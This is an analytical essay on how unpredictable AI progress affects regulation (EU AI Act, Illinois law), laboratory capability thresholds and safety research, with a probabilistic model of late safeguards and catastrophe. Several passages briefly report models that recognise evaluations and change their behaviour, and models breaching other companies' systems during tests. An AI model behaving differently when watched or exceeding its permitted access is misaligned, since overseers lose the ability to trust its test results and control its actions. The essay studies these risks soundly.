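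The experts who named the evidence dilemma soon had trouble keeping their own evidence current. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to its advisory panel, so an edition takes a long time to produce. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain why they published a first interim update within months of the January 2025 edition. Between January and August 2025, the length of software tasks that the best systems could complete with a 50% success rate rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours. Interim updates summarize research sooner but don't speed up the research itself. Bengio and his co-authors point out that effects on productivity and revenue take time to appear and more time to measure.

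A surprise in AI progress forced lawmakers to change the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft mostly sorted AI systems by intended use, such as recruitment or credit scoring. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so lawmakers added separate rules for such models before adopting the Act in 2024. They could add these rules without passing a second law only because they were still negotiating the Act.

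The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the current timetable. The duties for companies that provide general-purpose models were a late addition to the Act, but they took effect in August 2025, before much of the original plan. The Commission has been able to fine these companies since August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

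Recruitment systems and other systems in their category originally had to meet these duties by August 2026. Lawmakers postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up national authorities, so officials had failed to foresee delays in their own institutions rather than changes in AI. Even the postponement took eight months. According to National Law Review's *Five Steps for Amended EU AI Act Compliance*, the Commission presented it in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the old deadline.

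The Act also uses computing power to single out the most powerful general-purpose models. If a developer used more than 10^25 operations to train a model, the law presumes that it poses "systemic risk" and imposes extra duties. The equivalent figure in California, New York and Illinois is 10^26. These thresholds are easy to apply because developers know how much computing power they used without having to test a model's abilities. But they work only if computing power remains a good indicator of danger, and it may not. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, compared with a handful today. Many of the 200 may be ordinary by then. A dangerous model could also fall below the threshold, since Bengio and his co-authors attribute the gains of 2025 largely to better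 training methods, not larger training runs.

Illinois combines the computing threshold with a financial one. Under the law Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. This spares small companies the cost of audits, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

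Large developers must publish a safety framework, have independent auditors check each year that they follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, developers must begin filing basic disclosures on 1 January 2027, when a ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also takes effect. The framework, audit and incident-reporting requirements start a year later, almost 18 months after the signing. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it will grow about 14-fold in that time.

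Illinois lawmakers did not have to forecast that growth because they left each developer to define the capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and decide how to test for them. The law therefore depends on how well the developers' thresholds work.

### Laboratories and their thresholds

A laboratory's trigger rule usually works in five steps.

1. The company names a harm and the capability that would make it much more likely, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon.
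2. It states which safeguards a model with that capability needs.
3. It tests its models, ideally with tests that raise the alarm before a model reaches the threshold.
4. Senior staff decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, or whether they can rule that out.
5. If they can't, the company applies the safeguards and holds the model back until they are ready.

No step needs a date, but the rule works only if someone begins building the safeguard early enough.

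Anthropic's protections against biological and chemical misuse are an example of the rule in practice. The company published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, with a scale of AI Safety Levels, in September 2023. According to Anthropic's (2026) log of policy changes, its staff were still building the level 3 safeguards in October 2024. In May 2025 the company released Claude 4 Opus with those safeguards in place. Bengio and his colleagues report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar precautions with models that year. None of the companies could prove or rule out that its model was dangerous, and they treated that uncertainty as a reason to act.

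About 20 months passed between the first policy and that release. Anthropic had been preparing without knowing when its tests would become inconclusive, so it could respond quickly when they did. But in the same month as the release, the company widened the range of insiders that its level 3 security standard does not have to stop.

Giving early warning has proved harder. The 2023 policy called for tests with a safety buffer, so that a model could grow about sixfold in scale before reaching the danger level. A year later, Anthropic reported that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the buffer. Staff could not predict one with confidence using existing methods, so they relied on observation and rough estimates. They considered the risk minimal while abilities were improving smoothly with scale. *Anthropic's Risk Report (2026)* for August nevertheless lists as a limitation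 of its analysis that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

Anthropic lengthened the interval between its regular evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late and deciding that rushing would make the tests worse. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, it would grow about 2.4-fold between evaluations. Testing before each release shortens this gap for public models, but models that a company uses only internally may go longer without testing.

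It is also hard to tell whether a model has reached some thresholds. One of Anthropic's was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, the company replaced the threshold with a higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In April, it clarified that this meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

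METR later estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, which is close to a doubling, but it was relative to the pace just before October 2025 rather than the pace of 2018 to 2024. Careful people could therefore disagree about whether a model had crossed this threshold.

OpenAI moved through its cybersecurity thresholds much faster than a legislature could have responded. In February 2026 it treated a new model as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. About seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the higher "Critical" level, according to its *Path to Astra*. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later but limited its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Restricting access in this way is quicker than building a new defence.

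For comparison, Anthropic set a goal in February 2026 of building an automated system that could match the combined ability of all the outside participants in its reward programme to find ways around its biological and chemical safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished the system on 6 October, seven and a half months later. A company that started work on safeguards for the Critical level only when it reached High would have had about as much time as Anthropic took to build this one testing tool.

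A trigger rule also needs a company willing to accept its consequences. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied until February 2026, Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Readers generally took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. But Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that an escape clause already let Anthropic lower its standards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 removed the promise and turned the strictest security measures into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will adopt if others do or if it has a clear lead.

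Anthropic gave two main reasons for rewriting its policy. The first was that if it paused while others went on, less careful developers might take the lead. The second was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a halt. That incentive matters most when the tests are ambiguous, as they were for automated research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *responsible scaling policy v3* that he had pushed for the change for about a year and that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

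Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund also worry that Anthropic has become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies will retreat from their commitments too. They still came to see the change more favourably, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. The new policy requires a public assessment of overall risk every three to six months, including the risk from some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Williams and Freund prefer this to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept, though they note that it still relies largely on self-reporting.

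Competition and cost explain most of this change. Even without better forecasts, people could foresee that strong security would be expensive and that rivals might not pay for it. Unpredictability played a smaller part. The old policy specified safeguards two levels ahead, which Anthropic came to regard as too rigid.

The policy was still changing in late 2026. In April Anthropic said it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company has since concluded that rules on releasing dangerous models may need an additional rule on the speed of research.

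### Safety researchers

Safety researchers can't hold back a model or pass a law, so their plans depend more on when capabilities arrive. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a programme to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years, by mid-2027. The researchers planned to build an AI system roughly as capable as a human alignment researcher to do much of the work. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, before it could find out whether four years was enough.

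If superintelligence arrives early, it harms a plan with a deadline more than if it arrives late. Had it come in 2026, the researchers would have had three years instead of four and might have finished only the groundwork. Their work would still be useful if it comes in 2040, though methods developed on 2027 models might not suit the systems of that time, and funders might have lost patience.

OpenAI has since set a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (*Research acceleration*, 2026). For people who hope to hand much of alignment research to such a system, that date matters less than how fast AI progresses after it. Suppose AI becomes able to do useful safety research one January and dangerous enough to need the results the next. Researchers have 12 months, whether the first January is in 2027 or 2037. If progress after that January is twice as fast, they have six months,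 even if they predicted the starting date exactly.

The order in which capabilities arrive also matters. If researchers leave the hardest problems for an automated system that arrives two years late, and dangerous capabilities arrive on time, they will face those capabilities without the system or the work they postponed. If the system arrives early and the dangerous capabilities do not, researchers gain time. They must also check whether they can trust the system's work, which is harder if it can detect when it is being tested. Bengio and his co-authors report that some models can already tell when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, which gives its staff a short period for such checks.

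Tests can go out of date before they are finished. METR's longer set of software tasks was close to saturation within weeks of its release. A researcher who spends a year building a test therefore has to guess how capable models will be when it is ready. She can reduce the risk that it will be out of date by making it much harder than is needed to challenge today's models. If progress slows, the test will be of little use at first, but it will be usable later.

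Safety work can also go faster than planned. Anthropic's staff had warned that progress on a research problem "may be hard to predict", and they finished the company's automated testing system almost three months before its target date of 1 January 2027. A forecast of the margin must therefore allow for surprises in safeguards as well as in capabilities.

### How four kinds of rule respond to surprises

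A rule can apply from a fixed date, when a trigger occurs, or at all times, and it can also require scheduled reviews. These designs fail in different ways when progress is faster or slower than rule-makers expected.

| Rule | Example | Progress is faster than expected | Progress is slower than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | EU high-risk duties from December 2027 | Harm may come before the duties | Companies pay for compliance before they need to |
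| Trigger | Anthropic's level 3 safeguards | A model may cross the threshold before safeguards exist | The rule costs little until a model comes close |
| Standing duty | Incident reports, bans on particular uses | The duty applies at once, but may be too weak for a new harm | The cost stays about the same |
| Scheduled review | Yearly review of frameworks in Illinois | Rules can be out of date until the next review | Reviewers find little to change |

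Fixed dates help companies and inspectors prepare, and the EU's new dates apply whether or not the technical standards are ready by then. But a surprise before those dates can have lasting effects. According to The Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. A company that sells a harmful recruitment tool in November 2027 may therefore avoid the duties as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

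A capability trigger works whether the capability arrives early or late, provided that someone can measure the capability and that a safeguard exists. Measurement can fail when models already score near the maximum on the available tests. The safeguard may also not yet be achievable. Williams and Freund report Karnofsky's view that level 5, the highest on the RAND research organisation's security scale, is not currently possible. A rule that required level 5 for training a certain model would amount to a ban until someone worked out how to achieve it. The people who wrote the rule may want a ban, but they would then need a company or regulator that will enforce it, as Anthropic's change of policy showed.

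Standing duties apply without anyone having to recognise that a threshold has been crossed. A company that must report every critical incident within 72 hours has to do so whether its models improve slowly or quickly. The main weakness is that companies may comply only on paper. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that lawmakers could specify a risk report that is hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept its own policy separately.

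How well scheduled reviews work depends on how often they happen. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold in a year but only about 1.6-fold in three months. Xavier recommends that public bodies hold reviews quarterly or half-yearly, and that certain capabilities or incidents automatically trigger tighter access or suspension of a system. He wants these measures to work whether progress slows, continues or accelerates. His framework draws on published reports and research, and he has not tested it in practice.

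Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find. If every change requires a new law, acting on a quarterly review may take years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts that pace with the progress of AI, which in four years went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Lawmakers can shorten the process by delegating decisions. According to Mondaq, a recent executive order by President Trump lets the director of the National Security Agency decide how much training compute brings a model under the order's scheme. The director can respond faster than Congress, but the scheme is voluntary.

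Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports Amodei's call for mandatory tests of cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated-research risks. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would also require risk assessments and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI systems can improve their successors. Mathur adds that regulators could block training and internal use as well as commercial release. Such a regulator could wait for test results instead of predicting them, at least for developers within its jurisdiction. In December 2026, this was still a proposal.

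### Whether a law must predict technology

A lawyer might object that legislators have never needed foresight, because they state general obligations, such as taking reasonable care or not deceiving customers, and courts apply these to inventions nobody had imagined. Amodei relies on the same idea when he argues that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, although he doesn't think liability alone is enough.

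The EU's newest prohibitions show how a law can keep up with AI progress without lawmakers having to predict it. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the law if it designs a system for that purpose. It also breaks the law if it lacks adequate safeguards and such images are a reasonably foreseeable result that users can reproduce without significant technical changes. The recitals define adequate measures partly by the state of the art, so providers may have to improve their safeguards as better ones appear, even if the Act is not amended.

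Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European officials, academics and other specialists in 2024, and their answers offer some support for the objection. The respondents broadly agreed that whether AI rules last will depend more on how authorities implement and enforce them than on their technical details. Very few respondents came from industry, and the survey collected only their opinions. But late standards and slow national authorities caused the postponement of the high-risk duties, which fits the respondents' view.

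Obligations still depend on some foresight. Someone had to recognise the harm from AI-generated sexual images, and the EU added the ban two years after adopting the Act. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that much AI regulation assumes officials can list the harms in advance, while in practice companies adapt to the rules and harm moves elsewhere. Paz bases this argument on complex systems theory and doesn't measure how often this happens. A general duty of care would cover more unexpected harms than a list, but it would give companies less idea of what to do.

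A duty can also require a safeguard that nobody knows how to build. If even the best available filter does not stop a model from helping an attacker, a company could install it and still leave people unprotected. Lawmakers could instead require that the safeguards work, which would prevent the model's release, but regulators would then have to test the model and enforce the decision. Court-awarded damages are a poor substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible.

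The objection therefore defeats a broad reading of step 3, because most duties on AI companies do not require anyone to predict when a capability will arrive. Some of the duties that do depend on a date can instead take effect when a set trigger occurs. Foresight matters for safeguards that take longer to build than a developer can hold back a model, such as strong security against theft by states. Officials and companies need to know which capabilities might come and how long these safeguards take to build, and they need to start building before they know when the capabilities will arrive.

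## Estimating what unpredictability does to the probability of catastrophe

In steps 4 and 5 of the argument, unpredictability contributes to catastrophe by making safeguards late. How much it contributes depends on whether safeguards were likely to be ready in time to begin with, which cannot be inferred from missed forecasts.

### A model of the margin

Suppose a forecaster's beliefs about the margin, which is negative when safeguards are late, follow a normal distribution with a mean of m years and a standard deviation of s years. Her probability that safeguards will be late is then

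P(late) = Φ(−m / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal probability, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The mean is how early she expects safeguards to be, and the standard deviation is how hard she thinks the margin is to predict. The numbers that follow are illustrations, because nobody has measured m or s for any real capability.

Clara expects safeguards to be ready three years before people need them, with a standard deviation of two years. Safeguards would have to arrive more than 1.5 standard deviations later than she expects to be late, so she puts the probability of that at 6.7%. David expects safeguards to be three years late, with the same standard deviation, so he puts the probability at 93.3%. Both then decide that AI development is harder to foresee than they had thought and double their standard deviations to four years.

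| Expected margin | Chance of late safeguards, s = 2 | Chance of late safeguards, s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Clara: 3 years early | 6.7% | 22.7% |
| A tie | 50% | 50% |
| David: 3 years late | 93.3% | 77.3% |

Clara's estimate more than triples. David's falls, because he expected catastrophe and a wider range makes it more likely that he is wrong. Someone who expected a tie stays at 50%.

Greater unpredictability pulls every estimate towards 50%. That figure comes from using a symmetrical curve, not from anything known about AI. Someone who learns only that the future is harder to predict should become less sure of what she expected before, whether that was safety or danger.

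Clara and David can therefore accept the same record of missed forecasts and revise their estimates of the probability of catastrophe in opposite directions without either making a mistake. They disagree mainly about m, and benchmark forecasts have little bearing on when safeguards will be ready. The expected margin can also differ between dangers. Anthropic had its biological safeguards in place when it released Claude 4 Opus, but nobody yet knows how to meet the strictest standard of security against theft by states. Someone could reasonably share Clara's view of one danger and David's view of the other.

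### Counting one surprise once

When a benchmark result is far above the forecast, Clara could conclude that the dangerous capability will arrive a year sooner. That reduces m from 3 to 2 and raises her estimate of the chance that safeguards will be late from 6.7% to 15.9%. She could conclude instead that AI progress is harder to predict and increase s from 2 to 3, which also gives 15.9%. If she makes both changes in full, she gets 25.2%.

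She could easily make both changes without noticing. She might read on Monday that AI is ahead of schedule and lower m, then on Friday read an essay that cites the same result as proof that nobody can foresee AI, and widen s. Her estimate would have almost quadrupled because of one test score. But the more a bias in her forecasts explains the result, the weaker the result is as evidence that her range was too narrow. If she thinks the two explanations are equally likely and only one is true, she should average the estimates she gets from making each change alone, which gives 15.9%. Making half of each change, so that m and s are both 2.5, gives the same figure.

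With a longer record, Clara can check for double counting by splitting her average squared error into bias and scatter, as in the example of Ana and Ben. Suppose her past forecasts of margins had an average squared error of 5 (in squared years). Her standard deviation of 2 accounts for 4 of this, and a bias of one year accounts for the remaining 1. Correcting the bias gives an estimate of 15.9%. If she instead assumes no bias and raises her standard deviation to the square root of 5, about 2.24, she gets 9.0%. If she does both, she counts the bias twice, accounting for a squared error of 6 instead of 5, and her estimate of 18.6% is too high.

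Some records, such as the errors in Epoch AI's comparison, justify changing both m and s, but the forecaster still has to divide the same total between them.

If Clara has moved the arrival date a year earlier and left the safeguard date where officials planned it, she has already taken that year off the margin m. Reducing m again because governments plan around forecasts that fail would be another way of counting the evidence twice. She should subtract more only if she learns something else, for instance that officials respond slowly even after they know a capability has arrived.

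### How closely safeguards follow capabilities

The model so far treats the margin as a single quantity, but it is the difference between two dates, and people can change the safeguard date when they see the capability coming. If a is the standard deviation of the arrival date, b is the standard deviation of the safeguard date, and r is the correlation between them, then

s² = a² + b² − 2 × r × a × b

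A correlation of zero means that the date safeguards are ready is unrelated to the date the capability arrives. The table assumes an expected margin of three years and a standard deviation of two years for each date.

| Correlation between the dates | Standard deviation of the margin | Chance of late safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.5 years | 19.3% |
| 0 | 2.8 years | 14.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 years | 6.7% |
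| 0.8 | 1.3 years | 0.9% |

With a correlation of 0.8, safeguards come on average about ten months sooner when the capability comes a year sooner. Each date is as hard to predict as before, but the chance of late safeguards falls from about 14% to about 1%. Even if both standard deviations doubled to four years, the chance with a correlation of 0.8 would be 11.8%, still below the 14% for the more predictable dates with no correlation. So for someone with Clara's expectations, most of the danger comes from safeguards that do not respond to surprises, rather than from the surprises themselves.

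The correlation would be negative if the same event brought the capability forward and delayed safeguards. Grey and Segerie describe how this could happen in a race between developers, when one company's breakthrough leads its competitors to cut their safety evaluations short. They contrast AI with the pharmaceutical industry, where competition is also intense but companies seldom cut corners on safety, partly because regulators require extensive testing before a drug goes on sale. The safety of a new drug is also hard to predict, but the approval process limits the damage from that uncertainty by preventing sales until there is evidence that the drug is safe.

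How closely AI safeguards could follow capabilities depends partly on how fast AI improves once it can do most AI research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes three views of this. On the gradual view, AI speeds up research slightly before it speeds it up greatly, and each advance has visible effects before the next, so people would have years to respond. On the rapid view, AI systems improve their successors inside a laboratory, compressing years of progress into months before outsiders notice. Others expect hardware, data or missing theoretical insights to limit the pace whatever AI contributes. Language models drafted most of this review, and RAND researchers checked and revised it, so it is more useful as a guide to the positions than as independent evidence for any of them.

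The review also warns that if AI matches people at most valuable work within the next few years, many of the preparations it recommends would not be ready in time. In the model, this corresponds to a low correlation, because a safeguard that takes five years to build cannot be finished in time if the warning comes one year ahead. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind addresses this problem with an "anytime" approach to safety that developers could put in place if powerful AI arrives early.

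A faster response does not help everyone in the model. With uncorrelated dates, David's chance of late safeguards is 85.6%. With a correlation of 0.8 it rises to 99.1%, because he loses the lucky cases in which the capability arrives very late and the safeguards arrive on schedule. He needs a larger expected margin, from faster work on safeguards or slower work on capabilities. Speeding up safeguards when the capability is expected sooner, without slowing them when it is expected later, would help both him and Clara.

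### From late safeguards to catastrophe

A dangerous model may do no harm during two months without adequate safeguards, but a gap of five years gives criminals, or the model itself, far more opportunities. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes this danger with a hazard rate, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard is 1% a month, it adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

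Adding a hazard rate to the margin model gives a rough probability of catastrophe. Assuming the hazard applies only while a dangerous capability exists without adequate safeguards, the table gives this probability averaged over all possible lengths of that gap.

| Expected margin | s | Chance of late safeguards | Catastrophe, hazard 1% a month | Catastrophe, hazard 10% a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
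| 3 years early | 2 | 6.7% | 0.6% | 3.5% |
| 3 years early | 4 | 22.7% | 5.1% | 17.4% |
| A tie | 2 | 50% | 8.3% | 35.4% |
| A tie | 4 | 50% | 14.6% | 42.0% |
| 3 years late | 2 | 93.3% | 29.0% | 84.4% |
| 3 years late | 4 | 77.3% | 29.9% | 70.3% |

Clara's risk still rises with unpredictability, and by a larger factor than her chance of late safeguards did. The person who expected a tie now faces more risk as well. David no longer benefits much from uncertainty at the lower hazard. The wider range makes safeguards more likely to be on time, but it also makes gaps of seven or ten years more likely, and the two effects roughly cancel. At a hazard of 10% a month, a two-year gap leads to catastrophe nine times out of ten, so longer gaps add little risk and the better chance of being on time matters more.

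The effect of unpredictability also depends on the kind of danger. Gan, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes state hazard from step hazard. State hazard comes from having a model in use, so it grows month by month. Step hazard comes from creating a stronger model whose behaviour is still unknown, and it depends on how far capabilities advance, not how long that takes. The table describes a state hazard. If the whole danger came when the model arrived, the length of the gap would make no difference and only the chance of being late would matter. Unpredictability would then help David, as it did in the first table.

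Gan built his model to study proposals for slowing AI development. It covers a period of rapid progress that starts when AI fully automates software engineering and lasts 18 months at full speed. A laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the hazard of every later AI model. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which uses the same model, a laboratory at full speed puts half its computing power into capabilities and 5% into safety.

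The main unknown in Gan's work is how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. His scenario limits the hazard to about 1% a month and allows development to take at most 30 months, which is 12 months longer than at full speed. Without safety research, the most advanced model's hazard would be about 57 times the limit, so safety knowledge would have to halve it 5.8 times. If the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the total is about 17 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits. Even a regulator who could predict capabilities exactly would therefore have to know something about the productivity of safety research before promising to meet both.

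If development proceeds at full speed, the scenario ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. Under one of Gan's policies, the laboratory first learns about safety and then carries out the development it would otherwise have done. This reduces the probability of catastrophe to 8% when safety research has the lowest productivity the policy can tolerate, but customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If the regulator knew that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, a policy of this type could limit that loss to 4.1%. Customers therefore lose value because of the regulator's ignorance about safety research, even when no catastrophe occurs. However, Gan took the 75% figure from a judgment in a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose members expect fast progress, and his model leaves out how competitors would behave, so the comparison between policies is more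 informative than either probability.

The shape of the distribution also affects the results. A normal curve gives extreme outcomes very little probability, and AI progress may produce more of them than it implies. A Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is a bell curve with fatter tails. With Clara's original mean and standard deviation, it gives a 4.0% chance that safeguards are late, compared with 6.7% under the normal curve, because it moves probability from moderate errors to very small and very large ones. But the normal curve may understate the risk for people who expect a wide safety margin. For someone who expects safeguards to be six years early, it gives a 0.13% chance that they are late, and the fatter-tailed curve gives 0.7%.

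### Surprises that help

Unforeseen developments can be favourable, although most writers who treat unpredictability as a danger have unwelcome ones in mind. The effect of a surprise depends on what a person already expects. Suppose a surprise could add two years to the margin or remove two. Adding two years would lower Clara's chance of late safeguards by 6 points, from 6.7% to 0.6%, and losing two would raise it by 24 points, to 30.9%. Allowing for both kinds of surprise therefore raises her estimate even if they are equally likely, and good ones would have to be about four times as likely as bad ones to leave it unchanged. A good surprise would lower David's estimate by 24 points and a bad one would raise it by 6, so he should want more surprises of both kinds.

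Better safeguards would increase the expected margin. Anthropic finished its automated testing system almost three months early, and Gan reports that Amodei thinks current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan treats this as a reason for optimism, but one that a regulator still can't quantify. The same models speed up capabilities research, so the margin grows only if they speed up safety research more.

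Early warnings help by making the date when safeguards are ready correlate with the date when dangerous systems arrive. A failure that does limited harm can prompt companies and governments to introduce safeguards sooner, before more dangerous systems arrive. During developers' tests in 2026, models breached other companies' systems, and companies responded by delaying releases. Warnings are less useful if the dangerous capability first appears inside a laboratory, or if officials treat each incident as a special case.

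AI may also affect the world more slowly than its test scores suggest, which would lower the hazard. If the hazard in the last table were 0.5% a month instead of 1%, Clara's probability of catastrophe with the wider range would fall from 5.1% to 2.8%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Tools have improved a lot since that 2025 trial, but Naam's comparison of forecasts with real research work found a similar gap in 2026. It would be unwise to extend this reassurance to every danger, because attackers do not need approval from a company's legal department, and AISI found that cyber capabilities had grown faster than it estimated.

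The RAND review points out that forecasts influence what they predict, and that pessimism about AI progress may reduce investment or make people complacent. If companies and governments put off work on safeguards whenever progress seems slow, they lose some of the extra time that slow progress gives them to prepare.

### Unpredictability as an amplifier

Grey and Segerie's claim that unpredictability amplifies every other AI risk holds in most of the model's cases. It holds if we expect safeguards to be on time, and also if we expect a close race and a longer gap is more dangerous than a short one. It fails if we expect safeguards to be late and think even a short gap would be deadly.

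Grey and Segerie write that safety measures are left "consistently behind the curve" because researchers keep underestimating progress. This bias makes safeguards late on average, whereas unpredictability without bias would make them late in some cases and early in others. A planner who fully accepted this account would have a strong reason to move her forecast dates earlier and a much weaker one to widen her range.

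A better argument for the amplifier claim is that wide uncertainty makes preparation harder to justify. A finance ministry that would pay for a safeguard needed in 2030 may refuse if the date could be anywhere from 2028 to 2050. Officials pay for acting early out of their own budgets, while the harm from waiting falls on other people. In the model, this would reduce m as s increased, so unpredictability would hurt David as well as Clara. How often this happens is an empirical question, and Grey and Segerie give no examples.

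Grey and Segerie also collect estimates of existential risk. A 2023 survey of AI researchers found a mean estimate of 14.4% for the probability of extinction within 100 years, and the individual estimates they list run from 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They note that these people often give no time limit and define "doom" differently, so some of the range exists because they are answering different questions. None of these estimates separates the effect of unpredictability from that of other factors, so comparing them cannot test the amplifier claim.

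### An uncertain date and a confident outcome

Yudkowsky and Soares call the timing of smarter-than-human AI one of the "hard calls" that nobody can make. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they point out that Wilbur Wright once predicted that powered flight would take a thousand years, and that two years later the New York Times predicted a million or more. The Wright brothers flew about two months after the Times prediction. They argue that not knowing when a technology will come is different from knowing that it is far away. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless state as a known fact that smarter-than-human AI would be lethal.

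In the model, this view corresponds to an expected margin so negative that its standard deviation hardly matters. If safeguards were on course to be 20 years late, doubling the standard deviation from four years to eight would reduce the chance of lateness from almost 100% to 99.4%. Surprises in benchmarks would then barely affect the probability of catastrophe, though they would still matter for estimating when it would come. Only a very large favourable surprise, such as a solution to alignment decades ahead of schedule, would change the estimated probability.

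Because Yudkowsky and Soares don't infer danger from the forecasters' failures, their argument depends on their separate reasons for thinking that smarter-than-human AI would be lethal. Their comparison with Szilard is only partly helpful. He had a physical theory of how a chain reaction would release energy, and he was warning of what the weapon could do. Yudkowsky and Soares also have to predict that researchers will not learn to control such AI in time, which depends on work that hasn't been done yet. People have misjudged this kind of question before, as the long discussion of AI escaping from sealed computers showed.

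Someone could reply that the details of the path were always uncertain and that every path anyone has proposed is still dangerous. This is a fair reply if the argument for lethality doesn't depend on the details. A reader who is persuaded by that argument has little need for the margin model, but one who finds the argument only plausible should combine the two views. If she gives it a 20% chance of being right and otherwise agrees with Clara, her probability of late safeguards is about 25%, and most of that comes from the chance that the argument is right. Widening Clara's range to four years raises the total to about 38%.

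### Whether these probabilities can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to basing policy on any of these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they illustrate the problem with the 2022 tournament. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

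A better track record could not settle who is right either, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same, except that it reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. It would take about a hundred million forecasts scored with a logarithmic rule, or a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better. Overestimates of rare risks are therefore almost impossible to detect from a track record. The example applies to disputes over whether a risk is 1% or one in a million. It is less relevant to disputes over whether a risk is 5% or 50%, though these also lack comparable past events.

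The Forecasting Research Institute used the tournament to test whether forecasting skill goes with a particular view of the risk. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers and compared the groups' estimates of long-term dangers. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the results don't show that better forecasters are more or less worried.

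Superforecasters gave an average probability of only 9.7% to the AI results that occurred, against 24.6% for the experts, and they also thought extinction less likely. Their errors about AI progress do not show that their extinction estimates are wrong too, because a benchmark forecast bears mainly on when capabilities will arrive, while an extinction estimate also depends on safeguards and on how dangerous any gap in them would be. The 38 questions also covered subjects such as bioweapons and renewable energy, so a participant's overall accuracy is a poor measure of skill at forecasting AI. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so there was little difference in skill to compare with their opinions about risk.

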